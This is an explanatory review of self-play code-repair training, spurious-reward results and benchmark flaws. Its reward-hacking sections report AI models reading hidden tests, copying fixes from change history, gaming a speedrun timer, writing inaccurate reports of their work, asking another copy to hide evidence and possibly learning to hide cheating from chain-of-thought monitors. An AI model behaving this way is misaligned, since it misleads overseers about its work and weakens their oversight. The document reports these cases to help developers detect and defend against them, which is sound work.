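A model can turn an existing software project into training problems by breaking working code. The original code guarantees that a solution exists, and the project's tests can show whether the solver has found one, so nobody has to write a description or an answer for each problem.

Researchers were already generating bugs automatically before Self-play SWE-RL (SSR). SWE-smith produced about 50,000 repair tasks from 128 Python projects. BugPilot has agents add features to a project and uses the bugs they introduce by accident, because these look more natural than deliberate ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that such systems depend on a teacher model and keep making bugs in the same way even as the model in training improves. In SSR, their own method,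 the same policy acts as the proposer, which damages a project and hides the damage from the tests, and as the solver, which repairs the project.

### How SSR makes a bug

SSR starts from a repository, which is a project's code together with its tests and change history. The repository comes in a Docker image, a package that also contains everything the project needs to run. The proposer gets a command line and an editor but no instructions for running the tests, so it has to work that out by exploring. It then submits five files:

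1. a script that runs a selection of the project's tests
2. a list of the test files involved
3. a short program, the parser, that turns the raw output into a pass or fail for each test
4. a patch (a list of changes) that puts the bug into the code
5. a second patch that deletes or weakens tests that would catch the bug

Suppose a shop's software rejects expired discount codes, and a test confirms this. The proposer deletes the lines that check the date and then deletes the test. The remaining tests still pass, so they don't reveal the bug. The solver receives the damaged project and the deleted test, which the prompt presents as a new test that the code doesn't pass yet. The solver has to change the code until this test and the other selected tests pass.

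Hiding the test imitates real bugs, which often survive because no test catches them. It also specifies the task exactly without a description in English. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same pattern.

Two precautions stop the solver from cheating. Before the solver starts, software erases the project's change history, where the solver could look up the original code. This loophole had already appeared in evaluations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. Before marking a repair, software restores the original test files, so editing the tests doesn't help.

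The proposer follows one of two prompts that the researchers wrote. Under the first, it must remove large pieces of code. Under the second, it must search the change history for past improvements, such as bug fixes, and undo them. In both cases, it must also fix any trivial errors that would stop the whole program from running.

### Which bugs enter training

Each submission has to pass seven automatic checks:

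- The listed test files exist in the original project and include every test file that the proposer changed.
- The parser reliably gives a result for each test.
- The script runs on the original code, and enough tests pass.
- The bug changes at least a set number of code files.
- Enough of the tests that used to pass now fail.
- Weakening the tests makes some of these failures disappear.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug.

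In the last check, software restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass again. Mutation testing uses small bugs to judge tests, and this check does the reverse. It stops the proposer from padding a bug with harmless edits to reach the minimum number of files. It also rejects some realistic bugs. If a fault is split across two files and every failing test needs both repaired, restoring either file alone won't make any test pass.

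The proposer writes the script and parser used to check whether a repair succeeds, so the policy builds part of its own verifier. But the tests come from the project, which makes this verifier much harder to manipulate than a vote or a model's judgment.

SSR turns failed repairs into new bugs. If the solver restores the expiry check but compares the dates the wrong way round, the project now contains a mistake the solver made naturally. SSR gives the solver the project in this state, with the same tests to satisfy. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs. They add variety, because a solver that only saw deleted code would mostly practise writing missing pieces from scratch. SSR stops after one such reuse, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

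### The proposer's reward

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug. A bug that fails a check costs the proposer 1 point, and a valid bug that the solver repairs every time or never costs it $\alpha$ points. Any other bug earns

$$r = 1-s-\alpha s$$

Wei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so a bug that the solver sometimes repairs earns $1-1.8s$. With eight attempts per bug, the usual number in their experiments, the rewards are:

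| Successful repairs out of 8 | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Invalid bug | none | −1.00 |

A bug that the solver repairs more than 56% of the time therefore gives the proposer a negative reward, even though the solver can still learn from it.

For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order. The parameter $\alpha$ mainly sets how much more reward a valid but useless bug gets than an invalid one, and here the difference is only 0.2. As with Absolute Zero, the average reward over eight attempts is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. The peak is broad, since the average is 0.37 there and still about 0.24 at a solve rate of 15% and 0.25 at 40%. The reward is also a single noisy number,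 which gives the proposer no information about what made a bug easy or hard.

That probably explains why training worked almost as well when Wei and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward that ignored the solver. The proposer got 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. They still consider self-play useful, because the proposer and solver share weights and the bugs change as the policy changes. But the comparison suggests that competition between the two roles contributed little, and that most of the benefit came from a steady supply of valid bugs in real projects.

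### What SSR achieved

The experiments used a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A run lasted 150 training steps on about 2.5 billion tokens and normally used 512 GPUs, most of them to generate attempts.

Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. With one attempt per problem, SSR raised the score by 10.4 points on Verified and 7.8 on Pro, or roughly 52 and 57 more solved problems. The researchers put the usual standard error on Verified at about two points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain there.

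The SSR paper compares SSR with ordinary RLVR, using the same Docker images and training settings. The RLVR baseline also received issue descriptions that people had written or curated, along with the matching tests and the commands to run them. SSR scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The result is more impressive because the benchmarks describe each problem in English, while SSR's solver had seen only tests in training.

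The comparison doesn't establish that human-written issues are worse training problems. SSR can make many different bugs in the same project, while the baseline presumably had a fixed set of issues, so quantity and variety may explain the difference. SSR's policy also practises finding and running tests when it proposes bugs, which is useful in any repair. Single-attempt scores also can't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at repairs it could already make.

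The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| The policy only makes bugs | Repair performance falls |
| The policy only repairs bugs saved from earlier self-play runs | Worse than full self-play |
| The prompt simply asks for bugs | The weakest of the three prompting strategies |
| The prompt asks for removed code | Better |
| The two prompts, removed code and undone changes, alternate at random | Best |

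The repair-only result is the best evidence that fresh bugs matter. But the repair-only policy also missed the practice of exploring a project and running its tests, which could explain the result instead.

When prompted simply to introduce bugs, the proposer made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which taught the solver little. People, not the proposer, worked out that removing whole functions or undoing old fixes would produce better training material, and they put this in the prompt. Their choice of prompt affected the results more than the reward meant to train the proposer did.

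### Valid bugs that no programmer would write

Tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not whether anyone would plausibly make that mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what happens when tests are the only constraint on the proposer. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to break and repair single Python functions, and tested it on 127 tasks with bugs from four sources. People had written some of the bugs, two language models had produced others by accident, and the rest came from faulty model-written programs that people had edited.

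The proposer's bugs became harder for a fixed solver, and the solver became better at repairing bugs from a fixed proposer. On the realistic bugs, however, the solver's success rate rose early in training and then fell, most clearly on those that people had written or edited, as it adapted to a proposer whose bugs were increasingly peculiar.

Choi and colleagues fixed this with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. They mixed these bugs into the solver's training and gave the proposer a small bonus for changes that resembled them. Together, the two methods raised the average repair rate from 25.8% before training to 36.1%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary self-play. Either method alone improved on ordinary self-play by less than two percentage points. Using as few as 50 reference bugs also helped.

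Most of the improvement was on bugs from language models. On entirely human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of one or two tasks. That rate reached 67.5% when all the reference bugs were human-written. The reference set thus seems to steer the solver towards the kinds of bug it contains, so someone has to decide which kinds matter.

SSR has no reference set, but its prompts serve a similar purpose. When a prompt has the model undo a past bug fix, it brings back a mistake that a programmer really made. The experiments by Choi and colleagues covered only short functions, so they can't show whether SSR would drift in the same way during a longer run.

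### Where the gains level off

In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran SSR for longer on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare it with their own method. They also adapted Absolute Zero and R-Zero to repairing repositories. Each method used 12,000 training tasks per round. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
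| R-Zero | 42.6% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Absolute Zero | 42.6% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| SSR | 42.6% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Socratic-SWE | 42.6% | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

R-Zero's majority votes did not help with repairs, perhaps because votes are too noisy when many attempts fix only part of a bug. SSR improved in every round, but its gains shrank from the third round on, and after five rounds it had nearly stopped improving, at 48.0%. Xiao and colleagues had an interest in their own method ranking first, so the margins deserve some caution. Still, an independent group found that SSR's approach also works on a model other than the one the original paper tested.

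Socratic-SWE uses the solver's past attempts to decide which bugs to make next. A 27-billion-parameter model reads the attempts and summarises recurring mistakes, and the proposer writes bugs that target those mistakes. When the 9-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries itself, the score after three rounds was 49.8%, only slightly lower than with the larger model's summaries.

Socratic-SWE also rewards its proposer differently, based on whether training on a bug would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on 100 trusted tasks from an existing benchmark. This reward led to a score of 50.4%, compared with 47.4%, 48.2% and 48.8% for three alternatives based only on the solve rate. The differences among the three alternatives are small enough to be noise, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that solve-rate feedback hardly matters. A bug's relevance to real work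 may matter more, but measuring it required trusted tasks from outside the loop.

Socratic-SWE levelled off too, at 52.0% after five rounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed pool of projects, which gradually ran out of weaknesses to target. Wei and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained SSR on only the 23 repositories from which the benchmarks draw their problems. Although the model could specialise in those projects, it did no better than when trained on a larger set of other projects. A model seems to need new human-written code to keep learning this way, even though it can make new bugs indefinitely.

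### SWE-growth: a teacher helps choose the bugs

A valid bug can still be useless for training. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a solver four attempts at each of 63 generated bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so 79.4% of the groups of attempts provided no training signal for GRPO. This share depends heavily on the bugs and the model, and it was about half with a different pool.

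Their remedy is a teacher, a separate model whose weights stay frozen. One round works as follows:

1. The proposer breaks a project, and automatic checks confirm that the intended tests fail and the other designated tests still pass.
2. The solver makes four attempts at each bug, and the teacher makes four at any bug that the solver didn't repair every time.
3. If the solver always failed and the teacher succeeded at least twice, the researchers fine-tune the solver on the teacher's successful repairs.
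4. The updated solver tries again. GRPO then trains it on bugs that it repairs sometimes, but less often than the teacher does.
5. The proposer earns a reward if its bug qualified for either kind of training.

When the teacher repairs a bug, it shows that the bug can be fixed with the same tools and gives the solver an example to learn from, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum for mathematics.

The solver was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the default teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides SWE-bench Pro, Liang and colleagues used TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. None of the training tasks came from TerminalBench.

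| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| SSR, re-implemented at small scale | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| The same, plus demonstrations from the teacher | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Imitating the teacher on about 6,800 tasks, no self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, SWE-growth gained 4.0 points. SSR alone gained 1.4, demonstrations added 0.8, and the remaining 1.8 came from SWE-growth's way of choosing bugs and rewarding the proposer. Imitation without self-play did well on SWE-bench Pro but slightly reduced the TerminalBench score, so the model may have learned more general skills from practice on generated bugs.

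The choice of bugs for GRPO seems to account for part of the benefit. In the second round, SWE-growth's selection gave 31.7%, compared with 31.0% for training on every bug that the solver repaired only sometimes and 30.5% for a random selection of the same size as SWE-growth's. These differences are about the size of the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model. The researchers repeated the evaluations three times but report no repeated training runs, so the differences could be due to luck in training.

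The solver also received surprisingly little training. In the first full round, it learned from 36 examples and then from nine groups of attempts, in 14 weight updates altogether. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was one-sixtieth of SSR's peak value. It is hard to see how so little training raised the score from 28.5% to 30.2%, so another group should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it. Because the training was so small, the comparison is also weak evidence of how SSR performs at the scale of Wei and colleagues' experiments, where its gain on SWE-Bench Pro was more than five times as large.

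SWE-growth is much less autonomous than SSR. It starts from 101 issues that developers had already resolved, each with tests and a working fix. Before the first round, the solver also trained on successful repairs by another model, Kimi K3. Without this preparation, the final score on SWE-bench Pro was 30.5%. Relying on a teacher also limits the method, because fewer bugs qualify as the solver catches up with the teacher.

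An experiment with a weaker teacher suggests that the limit may be less strict than it sounds. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 192 of 688 benchmark tasks. The solver solved 195 before training and 208 after one round with this teacher. A teacher might therefore need different strengths rather than greater overall ability, in which case models of similar quality could help each other.

Liang and colleagues also emphasise that 25 of those 208 tasks were ones that both the teacher and the untrained solver had failed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each model attempted each task only once, and the untrained solver would probably have solved some of the 25 on a second attempt. In the experiment with the stronger teacher, the trained solver gained 65 tasks and lost 44, which shows how easily individual results change.

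Using more source issues raised SWE-growth's final score on SWE-bench Pro only slightly. Once additional rounds stopped improving results, it scored 32.0% with 101 issues and 33.3% with 1,000. On TerminalBench, it scored lower with the larger set, at 16.1% compared with 17.5%.

### Whether this leads towards superintelligent agents

Wei and colleagues call SSR a first step towards superintelligent software agents. They argue that an agent trained on human-curated issues mostly learns to repeat and refine what programmers already do, and that the supply of such issues can't grow forever. They hope agents can do in real codebases what AlphaZero did in Go.

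Their choice to use codebases answers part of the closed-loop objection well. They point out that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of the language, but would never learn what real software contains. A repository supplies that outside information, and SSR can use it without anyone labelling it. This reduces human work, since most projects have no organized collection of issues with matching tests.

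People still supply much of the loop, however:

| Input | Human-data baseline | SSR | SWE-growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code and its tests | People | People | People |
| A prepared environment | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| The bugs | Real or curated issues | The policy | The proposer, starting from 101 resolved issues |
| The choice of tests and how to run them | Developers | The policy | Developers |
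| Example repairs | None | None | The teacher and Kimi K3 |
| Prompts, checks and update rule | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

The tests matter most. SSR doesn't tell the proposer where they are, but its checks require test files that already exist in the project, and these tests define what counts as a repair. The proposer could do little with a project that lacks good tests.

The tasks also train the solver mainly to restore behaviour that people had already designed, because nearly every bug comes from removing or undoing something a programmer wrote. The solver may find a different or better way to restore it, but no task requires it to build software that nobody has built. Higher-order bugs change where a repair starts but not its goal. A model could become extremely good at these repairs and still have no practice in deciding what a program should do.

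Wei and colleagues' own analysis of the game gives another reason for doubt. Unlike in Go, where a player wins only by playing well, a sufficiently clever proposer in SSR could get the ideal solve rate without teaching the solver anything. For example, it could make a function fail at random and then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the change. It could also keep earning its reward by setting one narrow kind of problem and adjusting the difficulty so that the solver never masters it, as someone might set ever longer multiplications.

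They therefore recommend limiting the self-play. The proposer should stay close to its original instructions and draw on a wide range of real projects, and the model should keep learning natural-language skills from human language. The advice is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with AlphaZero, which improved by exploring its game as deeply as possible. If SSR works best when people's prompts constrain the proposer, more self-play alone can't take models past human ability.

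SSR has also not yet been shown to work at larger scale. All the SSR runs in the paper lasted 150 steps, and the researchers report that training became unstable and produced gibberish when they tried to scale it further. They don't know whether the cause is the settings, the long tasks, the base model or self-play itself. Their experiments used a single 32-billion-parameter model. The solver always saw all the tests it had to pass, which could reward fitting those tests instead of fixing the underlying fault. The researchers did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

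## Telling a real gain from a false one

Most evidence for self-improvement consists of benchmark scores, and a score can rise even if training has taught the model nothing useful. The reward may have had nothing to do with the gain, the model may have passed the tests without solving the problems, or the benchmark may be faulty. All three have happened with widely used models and benchmarks.

### Gains that the reward didn't cause

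In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
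| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A coin flip contains no information about the answer, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the answer key.

Random and wrong rewards didn't work on most other models. Llama and OLMo 2 models barely improved or got worse, and the OLMo 2 models gained significantly only when correct answers were rewarded. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, which rewards majority answers, on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

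Part of the explanation is that the Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python in their solutions, although they can't run it and have to predict its output. Before training, 65% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the rest, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers skipped this training and just made the model begin every answer by saying that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points, about half of the full gain. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

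It is harder to see how random rewards could favour any habit, since GRPO's scores average out to 0. One possible cause is GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops an increase. The lower limit is 0.72, and once the probability falls below that, further pushes downwards have no effect. Over many random rewards, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gain disappeared and scores rose or fell by chance. The 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but a later version of *Spurious Rewards* presents this bias as the explanation.

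Not everyone accepts that this bias explains the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes two alternatives. One is contamination, meaning the benchmark's problems or answers were in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that the bias is too small to matter and random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its probability among possible answers.

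*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) points out that if the model had memorised the problems through contamination, it should have scored well from the start. The paper explains the later gain by arguing that training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

Results on newer problems suggest that recall explains at least part of the gain. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Writing Python should help about as much on a new competition as on an old one, so that habit alone doesn't explain the difference. But each competition has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

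A developer can guard against such gains without settling this debate. The most direct control is a second training run with the same model, problems and number of steps, but random rewards. On MATH-500, subtracting that run's gain would leave only 7.7 of the 29.1 points to credit to rewarding correct answers. This estimate is rough, because the two effects needn't simply add up, but it is much better than crediting all 29.1 points to the correct answers.

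A random-reward run can also show what a model could already do, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses it this way. In one experiment, OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Adding a standard instruction to solve a maths problem before the strings sharply changed the outcome, even though there was no problem to solve. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The prompt can therefore bring out useful behaviour for random updates to strengthen, and Qwen isn't the only model family that needs a random-reward control.

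A bad prompt can also make the baseline too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, a prompt of irrelevant filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. A developer who compares a trained model with a badly prompted base model could mistake a difference caused by the prompt for learning. The fair baseline is the base model with the best prompt anyone can find.

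The remaining controls are to test other model families and to use fresh problems, and both matter for results in earlier sections. Absolute Zero helped Qwen2.5-7B-Coder about three times as much as Llama 3.1-8B. The best evidence that majority voting can do more than sharpen came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, but the same model gained 10 points on that test when coin flips decided its rewards. Recall of the test problems could account for some of the gain from majority voting.

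### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Random-reward runs don't detect reward hacking, because the reward does cause the gain when a model hacks it. A model can pass unit tests by storing the expected outputs in its program, by changing the tests, or by finding the answer somewhere in the environment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, saw two examples of the last method when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

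Cheating is common in finished models. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents tasks in ten categories, including coding and mathematical research, and plants opportunities to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

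A second set of tests gave lower rates but a similar order. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The rate depends on the scenarios, so neither figure for Opus 5.5 predicts how often it would cheat in another environment. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers planted.

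These rates describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the improvement during training came from cheating. Whether a policy learns to cheat depends partly on what it can already do. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy can't exploit a flaw in the verifier if it is too weak to stumble on it, and that Llama 3.1-8B resisted exploiting the verifier in an experiment where Qwen models of similar size did not. A small trial can therefore make a verifier look safe when a stronger model would exploit it. In a self-training loop, successful cheats also become examples for the next round, so the damage accumulates.

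A 2026 test on the CIFAR speedrun shows how much cheating can inflate a result. Contestants in the speedrun try to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on a single A100 chip as quickly as possible. In each of five runs, Claude Fable 5 started from the record program, which took 1.98 seconds, and had 100 million tokens to improve it. The timing software measured a 22% improvement. After auditors removed the illegitimate changes and timed the best program 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

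The 7.6% gain came from a real idea, training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later, which researchers already used in other image-recognition contests but which was new to this one. The other gains came from tricks such as moving preparation to before the clock started and searching for unusually fast machines. One program paused for 60 untimed seconds to let the chip cool. Fable often turned to these tricks after it had declared its legitimate work complete and an automatic message told it to continue. Its own reports were unreliable, and in one it claimed credit for features of the program it had started from.

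Developers have several defences, and each stops only some kinds of cheating:

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Programs that work only on the tests the model saw | Fixes copied from elsewhere, and hidden tests that leak |
| Restored test files | Edited or deleted tests | Stored answers, and tampering with other files |
| No access to change history or the internet | Looking up the original fix | Fixes memorised during training |
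| Human audit | Tricks that nobody anticipated | Cases that the auditors don't examine or don't understand |

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest value in a list, and it can see four tests. It could write a program that checks for those four lists and returns stored answers. Restoring the original test files wouldn't help, because the model never changed them. A fifth, hidden test would expose the program. But if the model can submit many times and see the result of each submission, it can work out the hidden test's answer, so a developer should also limit the feedback.

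Hidden tests can't distinguish a fix the model worked out from one it copied. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's change history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. If the model still solved everything it had solved honestly before, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the retrieved problems on its own. Counting every cheat as a failure would therefore have badly underestimated the model's ability. The reliable way to measure that ability is to close the loophole and run the test again.

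Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, told IT Brew that a simple instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep a model from cheating. But he warned that training can teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. A developer who penalises written reasoning that mentions cheating may get a model that cheats without mentioning it.

METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought. OpenAI had also told METR about broader misbehaviour by the model, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might only have learned to hide it.

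### When the benchmark is at fault

A score can also mislead even when the model behaves well, because the benchmark may mark correct answers wrong or contain problems that the model has already seen. Two benchmarks that researchers used to judge SSR and its successors have both flaws.

Engineers had already screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified for quality. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They still found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

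Those 59.4% amount to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If they are all effectively impossible, a model can't legitimately score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

A model might score higher without being more capable if its training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning recalled that parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

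This weakens the evidence for SSR but doesn't invalidate it. SSR's gain on SWE-bench Verified compares two versions of one model that had read the same text in pretraining, so contamination by itself can't explain the difference between their scores. But the results on MATH-500 suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model recall more of what it has memorised. SSR's smaller gain on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI at first recommended as the replacement for Verified, is a useful second measurement.

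OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. Frontier models' scores on Pro's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers reviewed the same problems separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken.

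*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set. The audit found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This estimate is lower, but the audit also counted fewer kinds of flaw.

If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken problems. Some of these problems have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models could have passed others with memorised or copied fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

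The audits can themselves miss flawed tests. For Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept wrong ones would mostly be among the problems o3 passed. The filter for Pro also left 445 problems without a detailed review. An audit meant to detect false gains should include a random sample of the problems the model solved.

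Even a sound set of tasks can give wildly different results depending on how the evaluators count cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR estimates this from more than 100 programming tasks and normally counts cheating as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and METR published three estimates in June 2026:

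| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and the Cursor figures show how wrong that can be. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model never did. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR considers none of the three robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Some of those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review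 didn't change its conclusions.

Estimates of how long people need for each task are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about these times. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Comparing models on one scale is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, as long as the evaluators treat cheating the same way for every model.

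Benchmarks also tend to cover the same kind of work as the rewards, because both need answers that software can check. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A large gain on programming tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at work that needs judgment, such as choosing what to research next.

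### A checklist

These checks start with what a developer has to do before training:

1. Find the best prompt for the base model and use that score as the baseline.
2. Remove the change history, block the internet, restore the test files before marking, and keep some tests hidden.
3. Read a random sample of the benchmark's problems and tests, including ones that the base model already solves.
4. Repeat the training with random rewards, and count only the gain beyond that run.
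5. Repeat it on at least one model from another family.
6. During training, track accuracy on held-out problems with known answers, since a model that grades itself can collapse while its reward rises.
7. Test the final model on problems that people wrote after its training data ended.
8. Compare pass@k before and after training if the claim is that the model has gained a new ability.
9. Read a sample of the newly solved problems. If the model cheated, close the loophole and test both versions again.

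## Handing the whole training run to an AI agent

In every training loop described so far, people made most of the decisions about how to train, although SEAL's model chose some of its training settings. Several groups have now given these decisions to an AI agent that can write files and run programs for hours or days. They give the agent a model to improve, a fixed amount of computing power and a deadline. The agent finds the data, writes the training code, runs experiments and decides which version of the model to submit.

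Each attempt takes far more time and computation when an AI agent handles the whole training run. A model learning mathematics can make millions of attempts, and a program checks each one almost instantly. When an agent tests a training method, one attempt is a whole training run, which can take anything from minutes to weeks. The agent therefore has to choose its experiments well and tell small real gains from chance. People normally still choose the score it has to raise. In the public tests so far, agents have worked on other models rather than their own successors, so success shows a skill that recursive improvement would need, but isn't itself recursive improvement.

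### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training code or data. Each agent had to raise the model's score on one benchmark. Pairing each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks produced 28 tasks.

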